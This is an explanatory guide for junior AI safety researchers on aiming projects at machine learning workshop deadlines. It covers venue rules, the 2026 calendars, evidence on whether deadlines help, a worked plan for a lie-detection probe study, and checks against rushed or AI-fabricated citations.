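# Using machine learning workshop deadlines to finish AI safety projects

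## Why mentors tell researchers to aim at a workshop deadline

Mentors in AI safety training programmes often tell junior researchers to aim a project at the submission deadline of a machine learning workshop, so that they finish the work and write it up. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of their work belongs to machine learning, a field that publishes mostly through large annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. Each conference has a main track, whose accepted papers are full-length and count as formal publications. Workshops run alongside the main track. They last a day or two and cover a single theme, and each has its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers.

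Mentors give this advice because time is short. MATS (2026), a fellowship that pairs junior AI safety researchers with mentors, gives its fellows twelve weeks for a project, and about three quarters then continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. Mentors usually have full-time jobs elsewhere. By default, a mentor and a fellow meet for thirty minutes a week, according to *What I like about MATS and research management*. Some mentors offer more time. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, Neel Nanda, who supervises interpretability projects, offered each pair of fellows an hour and a half a week.

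Finding a project can also take up much of a twelve-week fellowship. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (Boyd Kane, 2026) describes a team that spent about five weeks looking for a project worth doing, although most teams took two weeks or less. Kane and a coauthor submitted a paper to NeurIPS after the programme ended, and Kane then planned to keep working towards stronger results for the same paper. This is ordinary, because an empirical project always has another model to test or another baseline to tune. A team that waits until the work feels complete can easily wait through the whole fellowship.

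### How a workshop differs from the main conference

NeurIPS does not expect finished work at its workshops. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, who chair the selection of workshops, describes them as informal venues for discussing "work in progress" and future directions. It asks organisers to recruit enough reviewers to give every paper three reviews, with nobody reviewing more than three papers. The deadline for organisers to send out decisions is about a month after the suggested submission date, whereas the main conference takes about four months to reach decisions.

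Workshop papers can also be much shorter. For a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, Neel Nanda (2025) invited short papers of up to four pages and long ones of up to nine (*Call for Papers Open! Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at NeurIPS 2025*). Main-conference papers are also nine pages, so only the short format reduces the length. Organisers may also accept a broader range of contributions. An earlier workshop in the same series welcomed software, datasets and negative results (*Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop happening at ICML 2024*).

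All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, which means that organisers may post them online but they do not enter the conference's formal proceedings. Authors can therefore usually submit the same work to a conference or journal later. Some organisers also accept papers that are already under review elsewhere. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) was open to work at any stage, including papers then under review at NeurIPS. Moving a paper from a conference to a workshop is harder. Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers to exclude work that has already appeared at another machine learning conference.

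### What the deadline is supposed to do

Mentors recommend workshop deadlines mainly because the team cannot move them. Such a deadline is a forcing function, an outside constraint that makes people take decisions and finish work they would otherwise put off. If a fellow and a mentor set their own date, they can also agree to move it, and they will be most tempted to do so in the week when the results look weakest. A workshop's organisers can extend its deadline, since NeurIPS only suggests a submission date, but NeurIPS does not let them postpone the decisions, so any extension leaves less time for review.

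Internal deadlines can provide some of the same pressure if other people are watching. Kane's team presented its results to its mentors every Thursday, and Kane recalls that basically the entire week revolved around that meeting. MATS fellows also present a poster at a symposium for the AI safety community, on a date they can't postpone. But a team can get through a weekly meeting with slides and a poster session with good conversation, and neither requires a written argument that a stranger could check.

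A workshop's four-page limit leaves room for one claim, perhaps two, with the experiments behind it. A team with five loosely related findings has to decide which of them the paper is about, and it can then see which of the remaining experiments are worth running. A mentor could get the same effect by imposing four pages on an internal write-up. A post on a forum such as LessWrong, where many AI safety researchers share results, has no limit, so the author can put off the choice by including everything.

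In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez (2024) estimates that writing a paper takes two to four weeks or more, with a first paper at the long end. Perez explains that authors who set out their main results often discover that experiments are missing, and have to go back and run them. This seems to be the most valuable part of writing a paper. A careful forum post for sceptical outsiders would expose the same gaps, as would an internal deadline for a full draft, so the workshop mainly gives researchers a reason to start.

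Outside reviewers are harder to replace. After three months with one mentor, a fellow has heard the same person's objections many times. Workshop reviewers have agreed to read the paper and are seeing it for the first time, whereas a forum post may draw a sharp comment from the right expert or no comment at all. An internal deadline brings in no new readers unless someone recruits them. Still, a reviewer reading several papers within a month will not rerun anyone's code, so the reviews are best treated as second opinions.

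Finally, rejection does little harm. The authors lose a few weeks of waiting, but they get comments to work from and can still submit the paper anywhere else. They can normally do so after an acceptance too. This is a good reason to choose a workshop over a main conference for a first attempt. It is not a reason to choose one over a forum post, which nobody can reject, or an internal deadline, which a team can miss in private.

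### What MATS saw in 2024

MATS wrote down a version of this advice after reviewing its 2024 extension phase, which ran from April to July with 36 fellows. Almost all of them had applied because the main programme, then ten weeks long, had given them momentum but nothing close to a publishable result. The NeurIPS main conference deadline on 22 May and the ICML interpretability workshop deadline a week later both fell during the extension. MATS observed that such deadlines tended to become important milestones and shaped how fellows approached their work and what they focused on.

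MATS staff also noticed that fellows tended to focus on hands-on tasks and paid less attention to managing the project. They concluded that many fellows would benefit from aligning their timelines with relevant conference deadlines and setting milestones along the way. Suggestions for improving the extension included soft deadlines and projects scoped to fit the conference calendar, and MATS said it was considering both.

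The output figures look respectable. About 75% of MATS fellows released their research in some form, including blog posts and codebases as well as papers. MATS gave conflicting figures for acceptance. In one place, it reported that 57% of the fellows who released research had it accepted at a conference, which would be about 43% of all fellows. In another, it reported that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper.

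Neither version can show that deadlines work. Sixteen fellows answered the survey at the end of the extension and eighteen answered a follow-up about five months later, so one person in the later group changes a percentage by more than five points. Fellows with a paper to report may also have been more likely to reply. MATS had already selected the cohort from fifty applicants, partly based on their research plans. Most importantly, there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these fellows would have published without a deadline. Equal numbers of fellows said they had fallen short of, met and exceeded their initial goals. The staff's judgement is better evidence than the percentages because they worked with the projects every week, although their job is to get fellows to produce papers.

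Other written statements of the advice are hard to find. LASR Labs, a thirteen-week programme in London, comes close to building it into the timetable, since teams of three or four spend the last twelve weeks writing and submitting a paper. But teams can also meet that requirement with a preprint, which they can post publicly without peer review. Perez sets out detailed norms for junior collaborators, including weekly meetings and near-daily written updates, but does not tell them to aim at a workshop. Perez even counts the lack of immediate deadlines as a luxury of research, because it lets people work at a sustainable pace. At MATS, research managers work alongside mentors to help fellows with planning, accountability and writing, and with conference submissions. The advice seems to spread mainly by word of mouth, in conversations like those between fellows and their research managers.

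### Whether deadlines make people finish

For more than two decades, people who wanted scientific support for imposed deadlines could cite an experiment that Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published in 2002. Participants had three weeks to proofread three texts. They earned ten cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Some received evenly spaced deadlines from the experimenters, some set their own, and some had only the final date. Ariely and Wertenbroch reported that participants did best with imposed deadlines and worst with only the final date. If that were right, it would support the workshop advice almost directly, because it would mean that fellows should use someone else's deadline rather than rely on one they set themselves.

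The result did not replicate. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the experiment with 124 participants, at least forty in each condition. They reconstructed the materials because the original authors could not supply the instructions, and they doubled both the pay and the penalties. The kind of deadline made no detectable difference to the number of errors found, the days late or the money earned. The test statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, was 0.18, 0.35 and 0.22 on the three measures. A significant difference would have required about 3.07. Participants with imposed deadlines handed in the most tasks (52%), but chance could easily produce a gap that size. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier had given virtually the same results. Hyndman and Bisin conclude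 that intermediate deadlines get people to complete tasks earlier but do not improve performance overall.

The published version of the replication appeared on 15 July 2026 in *Psychological Science*, which had also published the original. Eight days later Wertenbroch asked for the 2002 paper to be withdrawn, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. In August Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data and wrote that the questions about them could not be answered from the surviving records. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) then published what they called evidence of fraud in the proofreading data in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, and discussed a second study from the same paper in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*. The journal retracted the article on 2 September, so mentors who have been citing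 it should stop.

Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, gave students laborious tasks to complete by a fixed date and let some of them set earlier binding deadlines for themselves. Many students wanted these deadlines, but the deadlines did not raise completion rates. The experiment resembles a workshop more closely than the proofreading study does, because students could not submit a task late and earned nothing for a partial one. In their later paper, Hyndman and Bisin explain that participants put the work off until the date was near, then ran out of time because they had misjudged how hard it would be. A junior researcher could misjudge a first paper in the same way.

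In a 2011 experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham, participants could earn $95 by logging 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60% of those who could spread the hours as they liked succeeded, compared with roughly 40% of those who also had to log about twelve hours in each of the first four weeks. Economists explain that a deadline can do harm by taking away the option of doing the work later, when conditions might be better. A person who would have used that option well is worse off without it, but someone who habitually puts off unpleasant work may still gain more than they lose. Bisin and Hyndman found a hint of who that might be. Students who gave heavy weight to the present procrastinated when they had a single task, which is much more like writing a paper, but controlled themselves when they had a series of tasks.

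It is doubtful how far these results apply to research teams. The participants worked alone, for small sums, on chores they had no reason to care about. They had no coauthors waiting for a section and no future employers who would see the result. The experiments also compared a final deadline alone with a final deadline plus earlier ones, so they bear most directly on the internal milestones a team might set before a submission. They did not compare having a final deadline with having none, which is the choice facing a fellow whose project could run indefinitely.

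The US National Science Foundation came closer to that comparison, and with working scientists. In 2015 it stopped setting submission dates for four grant programmes in the earth sciences and let researchers apply whenever they were ready. The magazine *Science* reported in 2016 that proposals had fallen from about 800 a year to little more than 300. This was not a controlled trial, and proposing research is different from reporting it in a paper. The count also doesn't show how good the missing proposals would have been. Some were probably hasty and no loss, while others may have been good ideas that researchers never got around to writing up. Still, the drop suggests that a fixed date has a large effect on whether researchers submit anything, even if it doesn't improve the quality of what they submit.

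## Choosing which deadline to aim at

A team has three main chances a year to submit a workshop paper: ICML in spring, NeurIPS in late summer and AAAI, a broader artificial intelligence conference, in autumn. The table gives the workshop dates and main-conference deadlines that ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI (2026) set for their latest round.

| Conference | Main-conference papers due | Workshop papers due | Workshop decisions | Workshops meet |
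|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 28 January | 24 April (suggested) | 15 May | 10–11 July, Seoul |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May | 29 August (suggested) | 29 September | 11–13 December, Sydney, Paris and Atlanta |
| AAAI-27 | late July; 21 August for the AI Alignment track | 20 November | 2 December | 22–23 February 2027, Montréal |

Individual workshops can differ from these dates. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 took papers until 8 May and released decisions on 12 June, four weeks after the date that was supposed to apply to all ICML workshops. Another ICML workshop, *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026), moved its deadline from 24 April to 1 May and then to 8 May. If the organisers of a NeurIPS workshop send their decisions late, the conference withholds their free tickets and may cancel the workshop. A team is safer planning for the first date a workshop announces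 than counting on an extension. Main conferences don't extend their deadlines, and ICML rules out extensions under any circumstances.

The workshop deadlines in the table are between 12 and 22 weeks apart, so a 12-week fellowship can fall between two of them. The longest gap runs from late November to late April. ICLR workshop deadlines, which are usually around the start of February, fall within this gap.

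The dates also move from year to year, so last year's calendar is good enough for choosing a season but not for scheduling anyone's time. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference* (Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues, 2026) includes a workshop that closed its call for papers on 29 October 2025, about three weeks earlier in the year than the AAAI-27 date. For 2027, ICML lists 14 January as the abstract deadline, nine days earlier than in 2026, but its workshops will meet on 5 and 6 August, almost four weeks later than in 2026.

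### How conferences choose their workshops

Conferences choose their workshops afresh each year and reject most proposals. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals. ICML received 247 proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and accepted 44, its workshop chairs reported (Neu and Paquette, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*). The chairs made the selection themselves, without outside reviewers. They first cut the list to about 70 proposals, all of which they thought would have made great workshops. Then they compared proposals on similar topics and made the remaining choices partly by "personal taste as scientists".

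A workshop that succeeded one year may not be accepted the next. Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers that belonging to an existing series neither helps nor hinders a proposal at NeurIPS. At ICML it can hurt, because the chairs prefer the first or second edition of a theme to a long-running series. They also give "AI Safety" as an example of a topic too broad to distinguish a proposal. Safety researchers can therefore expect narrower workshops whose names may change every year.

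The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop met at ICML in 2024, at NeurIPS in 2025 and at ICML again in 2026. NeurIPS 2026 has no workshop of that name, so someone who began an interpretability project in June 2026, hoping to submit it there in August, would have had to find another workshop.

They could not have known this when they started. Organisers had until 6 June to propose NeurIPS workshops and learned the outcome on 11 July, seven weeks before the suggested submission date. The gap between workshop acceptance and the suggested date was five weeks at ICML and eight at AAAI. Several NeurIPS workshops were already inviting papers by the time the conference published the full list. It is safer to choose the date first and the workshop later. Conferences announce their suggested dates months ahead, many organisers adopt them, and a paper on a current safety topic will usually suit more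 than one workshop.

These were some of the safety-relevant options in 2026:

| Topic | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Mechanistic Interpretability | Interpretability as a Science (Sydney); Interpretability for Discovery (Atlanta) |
| Safety of AI agents | Failure Modes in Agentic AI; Agents in the Wild | Agents in the Wild; Who Verifies the Agents? (both Sydney) |
| Alignment with human values | Pluralistic Alignment | Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems (Sydney) |
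| Evaluation | Combining Theory and Benchmarks | Trustworthy AI Evaluation (Sydney); Can We Trust the Judge? (Atlanta) |
| Governance | Technical AI Governance Research | None of that name |
| Security | Agents in the Wild | Foundations of Language Model Security (Paris) |
| Social effects | Trustworthy AI for Good | Trustworthy AI for Good (Paris); Child Safety in AI (Atlanta) |

Workshop titles can mislead, so the descriptions are worth reading. The organisers of ICML's governance workshop define its subject as technical work that supports governance, including evaluations, safeguards and access controls. Many fellows who wouldn't call themselves governance researchers do this kind of work. The organisers of Failure Modes in Agentic AI wanted small, reproducible ways to trigger a failure, as well as verified fixes, and they welcomed strong negative results. A team that can reliably reproduce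 one odd behaviour already has most of a paper for that workshop.

### SafeAI at AAAI

For several years AAAI had a general safety workshop called SafeAI, which older advice may still recommend. It is separate from the Safe AI workshop at UAI, a conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. SafeAI's 2022 edition took place online over two days, with organisers from universities, industry and the Future of Life Institute (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), in *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*). The fifth edition met in Washington in February 2023, so the series began in 2019 if it ran once a year.

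Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* that the organisers received 48 submissions and accepted 17 as full papers and 11 as posters. At least two members of the programme committee reviewed each paper. Much of the programme was about safety engineering, such as verifying neural networks or building a safety case for a medical device, but it also included a panel on artificial general intelligence and alignment.

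SafeAI's organisers published its proceedings on CEUR-WS, an open-access site for workshop papers, and warned authors that nobody could remove a paper after publication (SafeAI's *Submissions*). Authors could opt out of publication. Full papers were seven to nine pages long, including references, which is closer to a conference paper than to the four-page format now common at NeurIPS workshops.

SafeAI now appears to be dormant. Its website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still shows the call for the 2023 edition, and the workshop is missing from AAAI's 2024 schedule. There is no sign of a later edition at AAAI. Planning a project around SafeAI makes sense only after finding a current call for papers.

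AAAI still accepts safety work. Its 2026 conference included a workshop on AI governance, AIGOV, which took five-page papers and two-page abstracts. For full papers, AAAI (2026) runs a special track on AI alignment within the main conference. Reviewers there judge whether a paper addresses a central alignment problem and engages with earlier alignment research, so authors don't have to persuade a general machine learning reviewer that the problem matters. The limit is seven pages plus references. Decisions for 2027 came out on 30 November, ten days too late for a rejected team to meet the general deadline for AAAI workshop papers.

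### Workshop, conference, journal or preprint

A team with a finished project can realistically aim for a workshop, a main conference, or *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal that accepts submissions all year. The team can also skip peer review and publish a preprint or a forum post.

| | Workshop | Main conference | TMLR | Preprint or forum post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
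| Length | Often 4 or 9 pages | 7 to 9 pages | Flexible | No limit |
| Review | Usually two or three reviewers | Reviewers, with a chance to reply | Reviewers, with a chance to reply | Comments, if anyone leaves them |
| Time to decision | About 2 to 5 weeks | About 3 to 5 months | Usually a few months | None |
| Later reuse | Usually free to submit elsewhere | Counts as a formal publication | Counts as a formal publication | Usually free to submit elsewhere |
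| Attendance | Often one author in person | Optional at ICML 2026 | None required | None |

Fellows may not expect workshops to be stricter about attendance than main conferences, but they often are. In 2026, ICML stopped requiring authors of accepted main-conference papers to attend. They could choose to appear only in the proceedings if one of them bought a virtual registration. The workshop *Combining Theory and Benchmarks*, however, required an author to present each poster in person, and AAAI does not permit virtual presentations at its workshops. NeurIPS held its 2026 workshops in three cities, each in only one city, so a team in London whose topic fitted only a Sydney workshop faced a very long trip to present a poster. Before submitting, a fellow should find out who would pay for the journey and whether there is time to get a visa.

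Conference and workshop reviews differ more than the review columns show. At NeurIPS 2026, main-conference authors received their reviews on 22 July and then had a week to discuss them with reviewers. Workshops seldom have time for that. Actionable Interpretability, a workshop at ICML 2025, had double-blind reviews but did not let authors reply. A fellow who wants to learn how to answer criticism will learn more by submitting to a conference or TMLR, but it will take much longer.

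Main conferences are also less open to unfinished or disappointing results, which many first projects produce. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook has categories for negative results and for risky ideas with preliminary evidence, but it tells authors to expect a high bar for both.

TMLR has no submission deadline, so it doesn't give a team a date to work towards. It suits work that is nearly complete but too long for a conference. A TMLR paper may still reach a conference audience, since NeurIPS (2026) includes a selection of them in the poster sessions of its journal track.

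Posting a preprint rarely rules out the other three options. ICML lets authors post one before or during review, as long as they don't advertise it as an ICML submission. For many safety projects, the best plan is to submit to a workshop and post the preprint in the same week, so that people can read the work before the workshop makes its decision.

### Submitting the same work twice

ICML forbids authors to submit a paper that is substantially similar to one they have published, or have under review, at another conference or journal. But it makes an exception for work presented at workshops without published proceedings, such as those at NeurIPS.

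AAAI workshops need more care because AAAI no longer publishes workshop papers and lets organisers arrange publication elsewhere. In 2026 the organisers of its health workshop published all the workshop's papers with Springer, as Abbasi-Asl and colleagues describe. AIGOV put papers in its proceedings that year unless their authors opted out. Papers in proceedings like these fall outside ICML's exception, so authors who plan a longer version should opt out, or choose another workshop if they can't.

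When a workshop accepts papers under review elsewhere, as the interpretability workshop at ICML 2026 did, a team can submit the same paper to the workshop and a conference. This was unusually easy that spring because NeurIPS main-conference papers were due on 6 May and the workshop's papers on 8 May. A team could submit one draft to both, then hear from the workshop more than three months before hearing from NeurIPS.

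The same approach works in August. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS also took papers that were under review for the main conference. In 2026, NeurIPS authors had their main-conference reviews by 22 July, more than five weeks before the suggested submission date for workshops, which left time to fix the problems and submit a better version. NeurIPS announced main-conference decisions on 24 September, almost four weeks after the suggested date, so authors who waited for a rejection would have been too late.

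Authors have less freedom once a conference has accepted the paper. The interpretability workshop at ICML 2026 took papers already accepted at that year's main conference. Actionable Interpretability did the same in 2025, through a separate track with no second peer review. NeurIPS discourages this, and Zamzmi and colleagues tell organisers that work in the main programme should not also appear at a workshop. A team that has submitted the same paper to a NeurIPS workshop and the main conference should therefore expect to withdraw it from the workshop if the conference accepts it. The rules differ even between workshops in the same series, so the only reliable guide is the current call for papers.

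### Which target to choose

A workshop is the right first target when the team has one interesting result, expects to have the main evidence for it by the deadline, and can name two or three workshop themes it would fit. The result can be negative or preliminary. It helps if the deadline falls near the end of the fellowship, while the mentor is still meeting the team every week. A deadline in the third week is too early to be useful, and one four months after the fellowship ends is only slightly better. Teams should also check the attendance rules before choosing a workshop.

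It makes sense to go straight to a main conference when the experiments already support a full-length paper and the authors have time to compare their method with the obvious alternatives. Submitting to a workshop first would only delay such a paper, unless the workshop accepts work under review and the team can submit to both. An experienced coauthor also matters, because a first-time author will find it hard to judge whether the evidence is strong enough. If the work focuses on alignment, authors have a second chance the same summer through the AAAI track. NeurIPS authors can withdraw at any point, so a team with discouraging reviews in July 2026 could have withdrawn, revised the paper and submitted it to AAAI by 21 August.

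Sometimes no workshop deadline suits a project. If a team has found a flaw in a safety test that developers are using now, it should tell the people affected and publish as soon as that is safe, regardless of conference dates. A conceptual argument whose likely critics all read the same forum will probably get better objections there than from three assigned reviewers. If the next suitable workshop is five months away, its deadline won't help the team finish soon. The team can instead set a date for a preprint, ask two researchers outside the project to read the draft that week, and submit to TMLR or a later workshop once it has their comments.

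## Planning back from the deadline without rushing the science

Once a team has chosen a deadline, it should work out when to stop experimenting. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Neel Nanda recommends switching to writing a month before a conference deadline. This is one supervisor's rule, drawn from more than twenty papers, mostly on interpretability. It fits Perez's estimate of how long a first paper takes to write.

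A four-page workshop paper contains less prose than the conference papers Nanda has in mind, and AI tools have made prose quicker to write. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) considers what happens to science if a competent researcher can get from an idea to a manuscript in days. But typing was only part of the month's work, since the team also has to repeat experiments, wait for people to read drafts and sometimes abandon a claim.

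### From results to a draft

The team begins by listing what it has learned. Nanda suggests showing the list to someone else and asking how comfortable the team would be defending each item. The team then chooses one to three claims for the paper, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. Everything else goes in an appendix or stays out. One important claim with strong evidence can be enough.

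A team also needs to decide how strong each claim should be. Showing that one model does something takes far less evidence than showing that models generally do it, so a team short of time can often rescue a paper by making the narrower claim.

At this point the team starts a new experiment only if one of the chosen claims would fail without it, and leaves interesting side results for later. A complete ban on new experiments wouldn't work, because writing often reveals that one is missing, as Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, and Perez both point out.

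The re-checks come next. Nanda, who thinks many published papers are "basically false or wildly misleading", advises verifying every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them, before starting to write. That figure is a rule of thumb, and the unchecked quarter shouldn't include anything the main claim depends on. Nanda also suggests rebuilding critical experiments in a different way. A coauthor could write a new script from the description in the paper, without looking at the original code, which would also show whether the description is complete.

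The team starts writing only then. It outlines the introduction, then the whole paper, and makes the figures before turning the outline into prose. Nanda recommends getting feedback at each stage, since a supervisor can comment on bullet points much faster than on eight dense pages. That matters to a fellow who sees a mentor for half an hour a week. Fellows without an available mentor can swap drafts with another team. A couple of days before the deadline, the team decides whether to submit.

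### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two fellows start a twelve-week project on 1 June 2026 and aim for 29 August, the suggested date for NeurIPS workshop papers. They want to know whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, can detect when the model is lying. They hope to test five models, and also to show that the probe works in several languages and flags a lie before the model finishes its answer. The obvious alternative to a probe is to give the transcript to a second model and ask whether the first one lied.

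Counting back a month from the deadline puts the start of writing on 29 July, which leaves just over eight weeks for research.

| Dates | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–14 June | Settle the question, collect true and false answers, get one model running |
| 15 June–19 July | Run the main experiments, with the second-model baseline from the start |
| 20–28 July | List the findings, choose the claims, run whatever those claims still need |
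| 29 July–5 August | Stop new experiments and re-check the old ones |
| 6–11 August | Outline the paper, make the figures, show both to the mentor |
| 12–18 August | Write a full draft |
| 19–25 August | Get comments from the mentor and two outsiders, then revise |
| 26–27 August | Run the final checks and decide whether to submit |
| 28 August | Submit, a day early |

The twelve weeks end on 23 August, six days before the deadline. The mentor therefore needs the full draft by about the 19th, and fellows without an extension will be revising in their own time.

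Suppose a fault in the data sets them back three weeks, and by 20 July they have results for only one model. They shouldn't take the lost time out of August, because that is when they check their work. They can drop the claims about other languages and early warning, then cut the five models to two and reword the main claim so that it covers only those two and is still true.

They keep the comparison with the second model, because without it nobody can tell whether the probe is worth using. They also keep the checks for bugs, such as confirming that a probe trained on shuffled labels does no better than guessing and that no question appears in both the training and the test data. They keep the stated limitations and add to them, since the paper now covers only two models in one language.

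### How rushing shows in a paper

Researchers can easily produce weak baselines by accident, because they spend weeks tuning their own method and an hour on the alternative. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* warns against this bias. The team can check for it by counting the settings or prompts it tried for each method. If the probe got forty attempts and the second model got one prompt, the fellows should spend a day improving the prompt before they compare the two. They can also ask someone outside the project what that person would have used instead.

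Hurried authors tend to show the examples that look best. They can correct for this by printing ten randomly chosen examples in the appendix and checking whether a reader would still reach the same conclusion. A single example is enough only to show that something can happen. It also helps to mark which results the team predicted and which it noticed afterwards, because a result is weaker evidence for an explanation that came after it.

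A team can check for overclaiming by giving a colleague the figures and tables without the abstract and asking what the colleague concludes from them. If the colleague's conclusions are weaker than the abstract's claims, the team should revise the abstract. Teams should be especially wary of borderline statistics. Nanda cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which those with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.) A team with a p-value in the higher range should repeat the experiment with more data or claim less.

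Unchecked AI output can do more damage than the other three, because it can discredit a paper whose experiments are sound. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences for references to works that don't exist. They found at least one such reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025. In 2025, 4.0% of workshop papers and 1.9% of main-conference papers had one, though the study can't show whether hurry or lighter reviewing explains the gap. AI may not have invented all of these references, since authors also copy faulty entries from search engines and reference managers.

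Reviewers can't be relied on to notice fabricated citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 of them in 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Each paper had passed three to five reviewers. The penalties have also become serious. In 2026, ACL, a language-processing conference, rejected papers it had already accepted. The preprint site arXiv now bans authors for a year when a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check a model's output (FlowingData, 2026). After the ban, they must have each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. Such evidence includes invented references and leftover instructions from the model to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026).

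One author should open every reference, confirm the title and authors, and find the passage that supports the sentence citing it. The last step matters because, as the librarian Aaron Tay notes, AI tools that retrieve real papers can still cite them for claims the papers don't support. Another author should compare every number in the text with the output of the code.

AI can help with some of this checking. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes, such as a paper that gives 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. It cost less than fifty cents a paper. Human experts confirmed 83% of the problems it flagged in a sample of published papers, and it found 60% of the mistakes the researchers planted in another set. Newer models should do better. But the researchers told the checker to ignore experimental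 design, so a paper with a weak baseline can still get a clean report from a tool like this.

### When to miss the deadline on purpose

The team should let the deadline pass if any of these is still true two days before it:

- The main result changed when someone re-ran the experiment, and nobody knows why.
- Nobody has re-run the main experiment.
- The paper claims an improvement but leaves out the strongest obvious baseline.
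- The argument works only if the authors omit a result they have seen.
- One of the authors wouldn't defend the main claim to a sceptical expert.
- The findings could help someone misuse a model, and nobody has decided whether publishing them is safe.

Narrowing the paper will sometimes solve the problem. If the second model beats the probe, the fellows can report that result, which many workshops will accept. If three quarters of the experiments haven't been rechecked, removing the less important ones may be enough.

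It is best to agree on these conditions in the first week and have the mentor apply them, because by late August the authors will badly want to submit. The conditions also have to be about whether the paper's claims are true. Ugly figures and modest results aren't good reasons to wait, because a team that can skip the deadline when the work feels unfinished loses the benefit of having one.

Missing a deadline does have a downside. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025), a position paper, argues that AI research is now often out of date by the time its authors present it. In the example, the next large set of workshop deadlines comes twelve weeks later, at AAAI, and the fellows should choose their new date that same week. Going back to the research at this stage is normal, and Nanda tells junior researchers that it doesn't mean they have done anything wrong.

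### Deadlines can also change what people study

A deeper objection to deadlines is that they influence which questions researchers ask, and careful planning doesn't answer it. Lee (2018), in *Submit to journals*, argued that the deadlines of the largest machine learning conferences had put the field on a three-month cycle. Before each deadline, people worked into the night and competed for shared computers, which sat underused for weeks afterward. Some skipped critical experiments. Since everyone was submitting at once, nobody had time to read a colleague's draft. Lee's larger worry was that researchers would choose questions they could answer in three months and neglect slower work, such as developing metrics or defining what it means for a model to be interpretable.

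Lee wanted researchers to submit more to journals, which take papers all year, and opposed using conference deadlines as a "forcing function to start and finish work". This directly contradicts the advice mentors give. But Lee still thought deadlines usefully motivated researchers to write up parts of a larger project, and wanted conferences to give more room to workshops on unfinished research. Lee acknowledged the irony of submitting the essay itself to a workshop.

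A team that finishes its experiments a month early avoids the rush for computers and can book its readers in July. It is harder to keep the deadline from influencing which question the team chooses. A twelve-week fellowship already limits the length of a project, so a workshop deadline adds little pressure. But in an extension of six to twelve months, a fellow who goes from one workshop to the next voluntarily accepts Lee's three-month limit. That fellow would do better to plan one longer project and submit a finished part of it.

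Nanda sees a similar danger in aiming for acceptance from the start, because researchers may choose questions that look good over ones that matter. Nanda advises mentees to do the best science they can for most of the project and make it conference-friendly only at the end. If those changes made the work worse, they can undo them before posting the preprint. But Nanda also tells beginners to prefer projects with an obvious story, such as one method beating another on a standard measure. This is sensible for a first paper, but it pushes people towards the safe questions that worried Lee.

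Defenders of workshop deadlines can fairly say that an early version of a non-archival paper does little lasting harm when only reviewers see it, because the authors can still correct and extend it. A preprint can do more harm, because other people may read, cite and build on it immediately and never see a later correction. Some computing researchers post work precisely because a conference might reject it, as *Everyone Else Does It* (2025) found, so readers often see papers that no reviewer has approved. Later review may also miss the errors. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that conferences can't practically reform their reviewing enough to keep flawed papers out.

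A team that still has doubts can submit to the workshop and wait for the reviews before posting a preprint. It should first ask the organisers whether they will post accepted papers online.

### Whether deadline-driven papers are worse

There is little direct evidence, and none of it concerns workshop papers. The closest is *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon et al., 2025), which examined 28,086 submissions to ICLR. The conference accepted 44% of papers submitted at least a week early and about 43% of last-minute ones. Across all the papers, the correlation between submitting earlier and getting accepted was close to zero, at about 0.05. Even that could arise because well-organised teams both finish early and write better papers. Every author faced a deadline, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without one.

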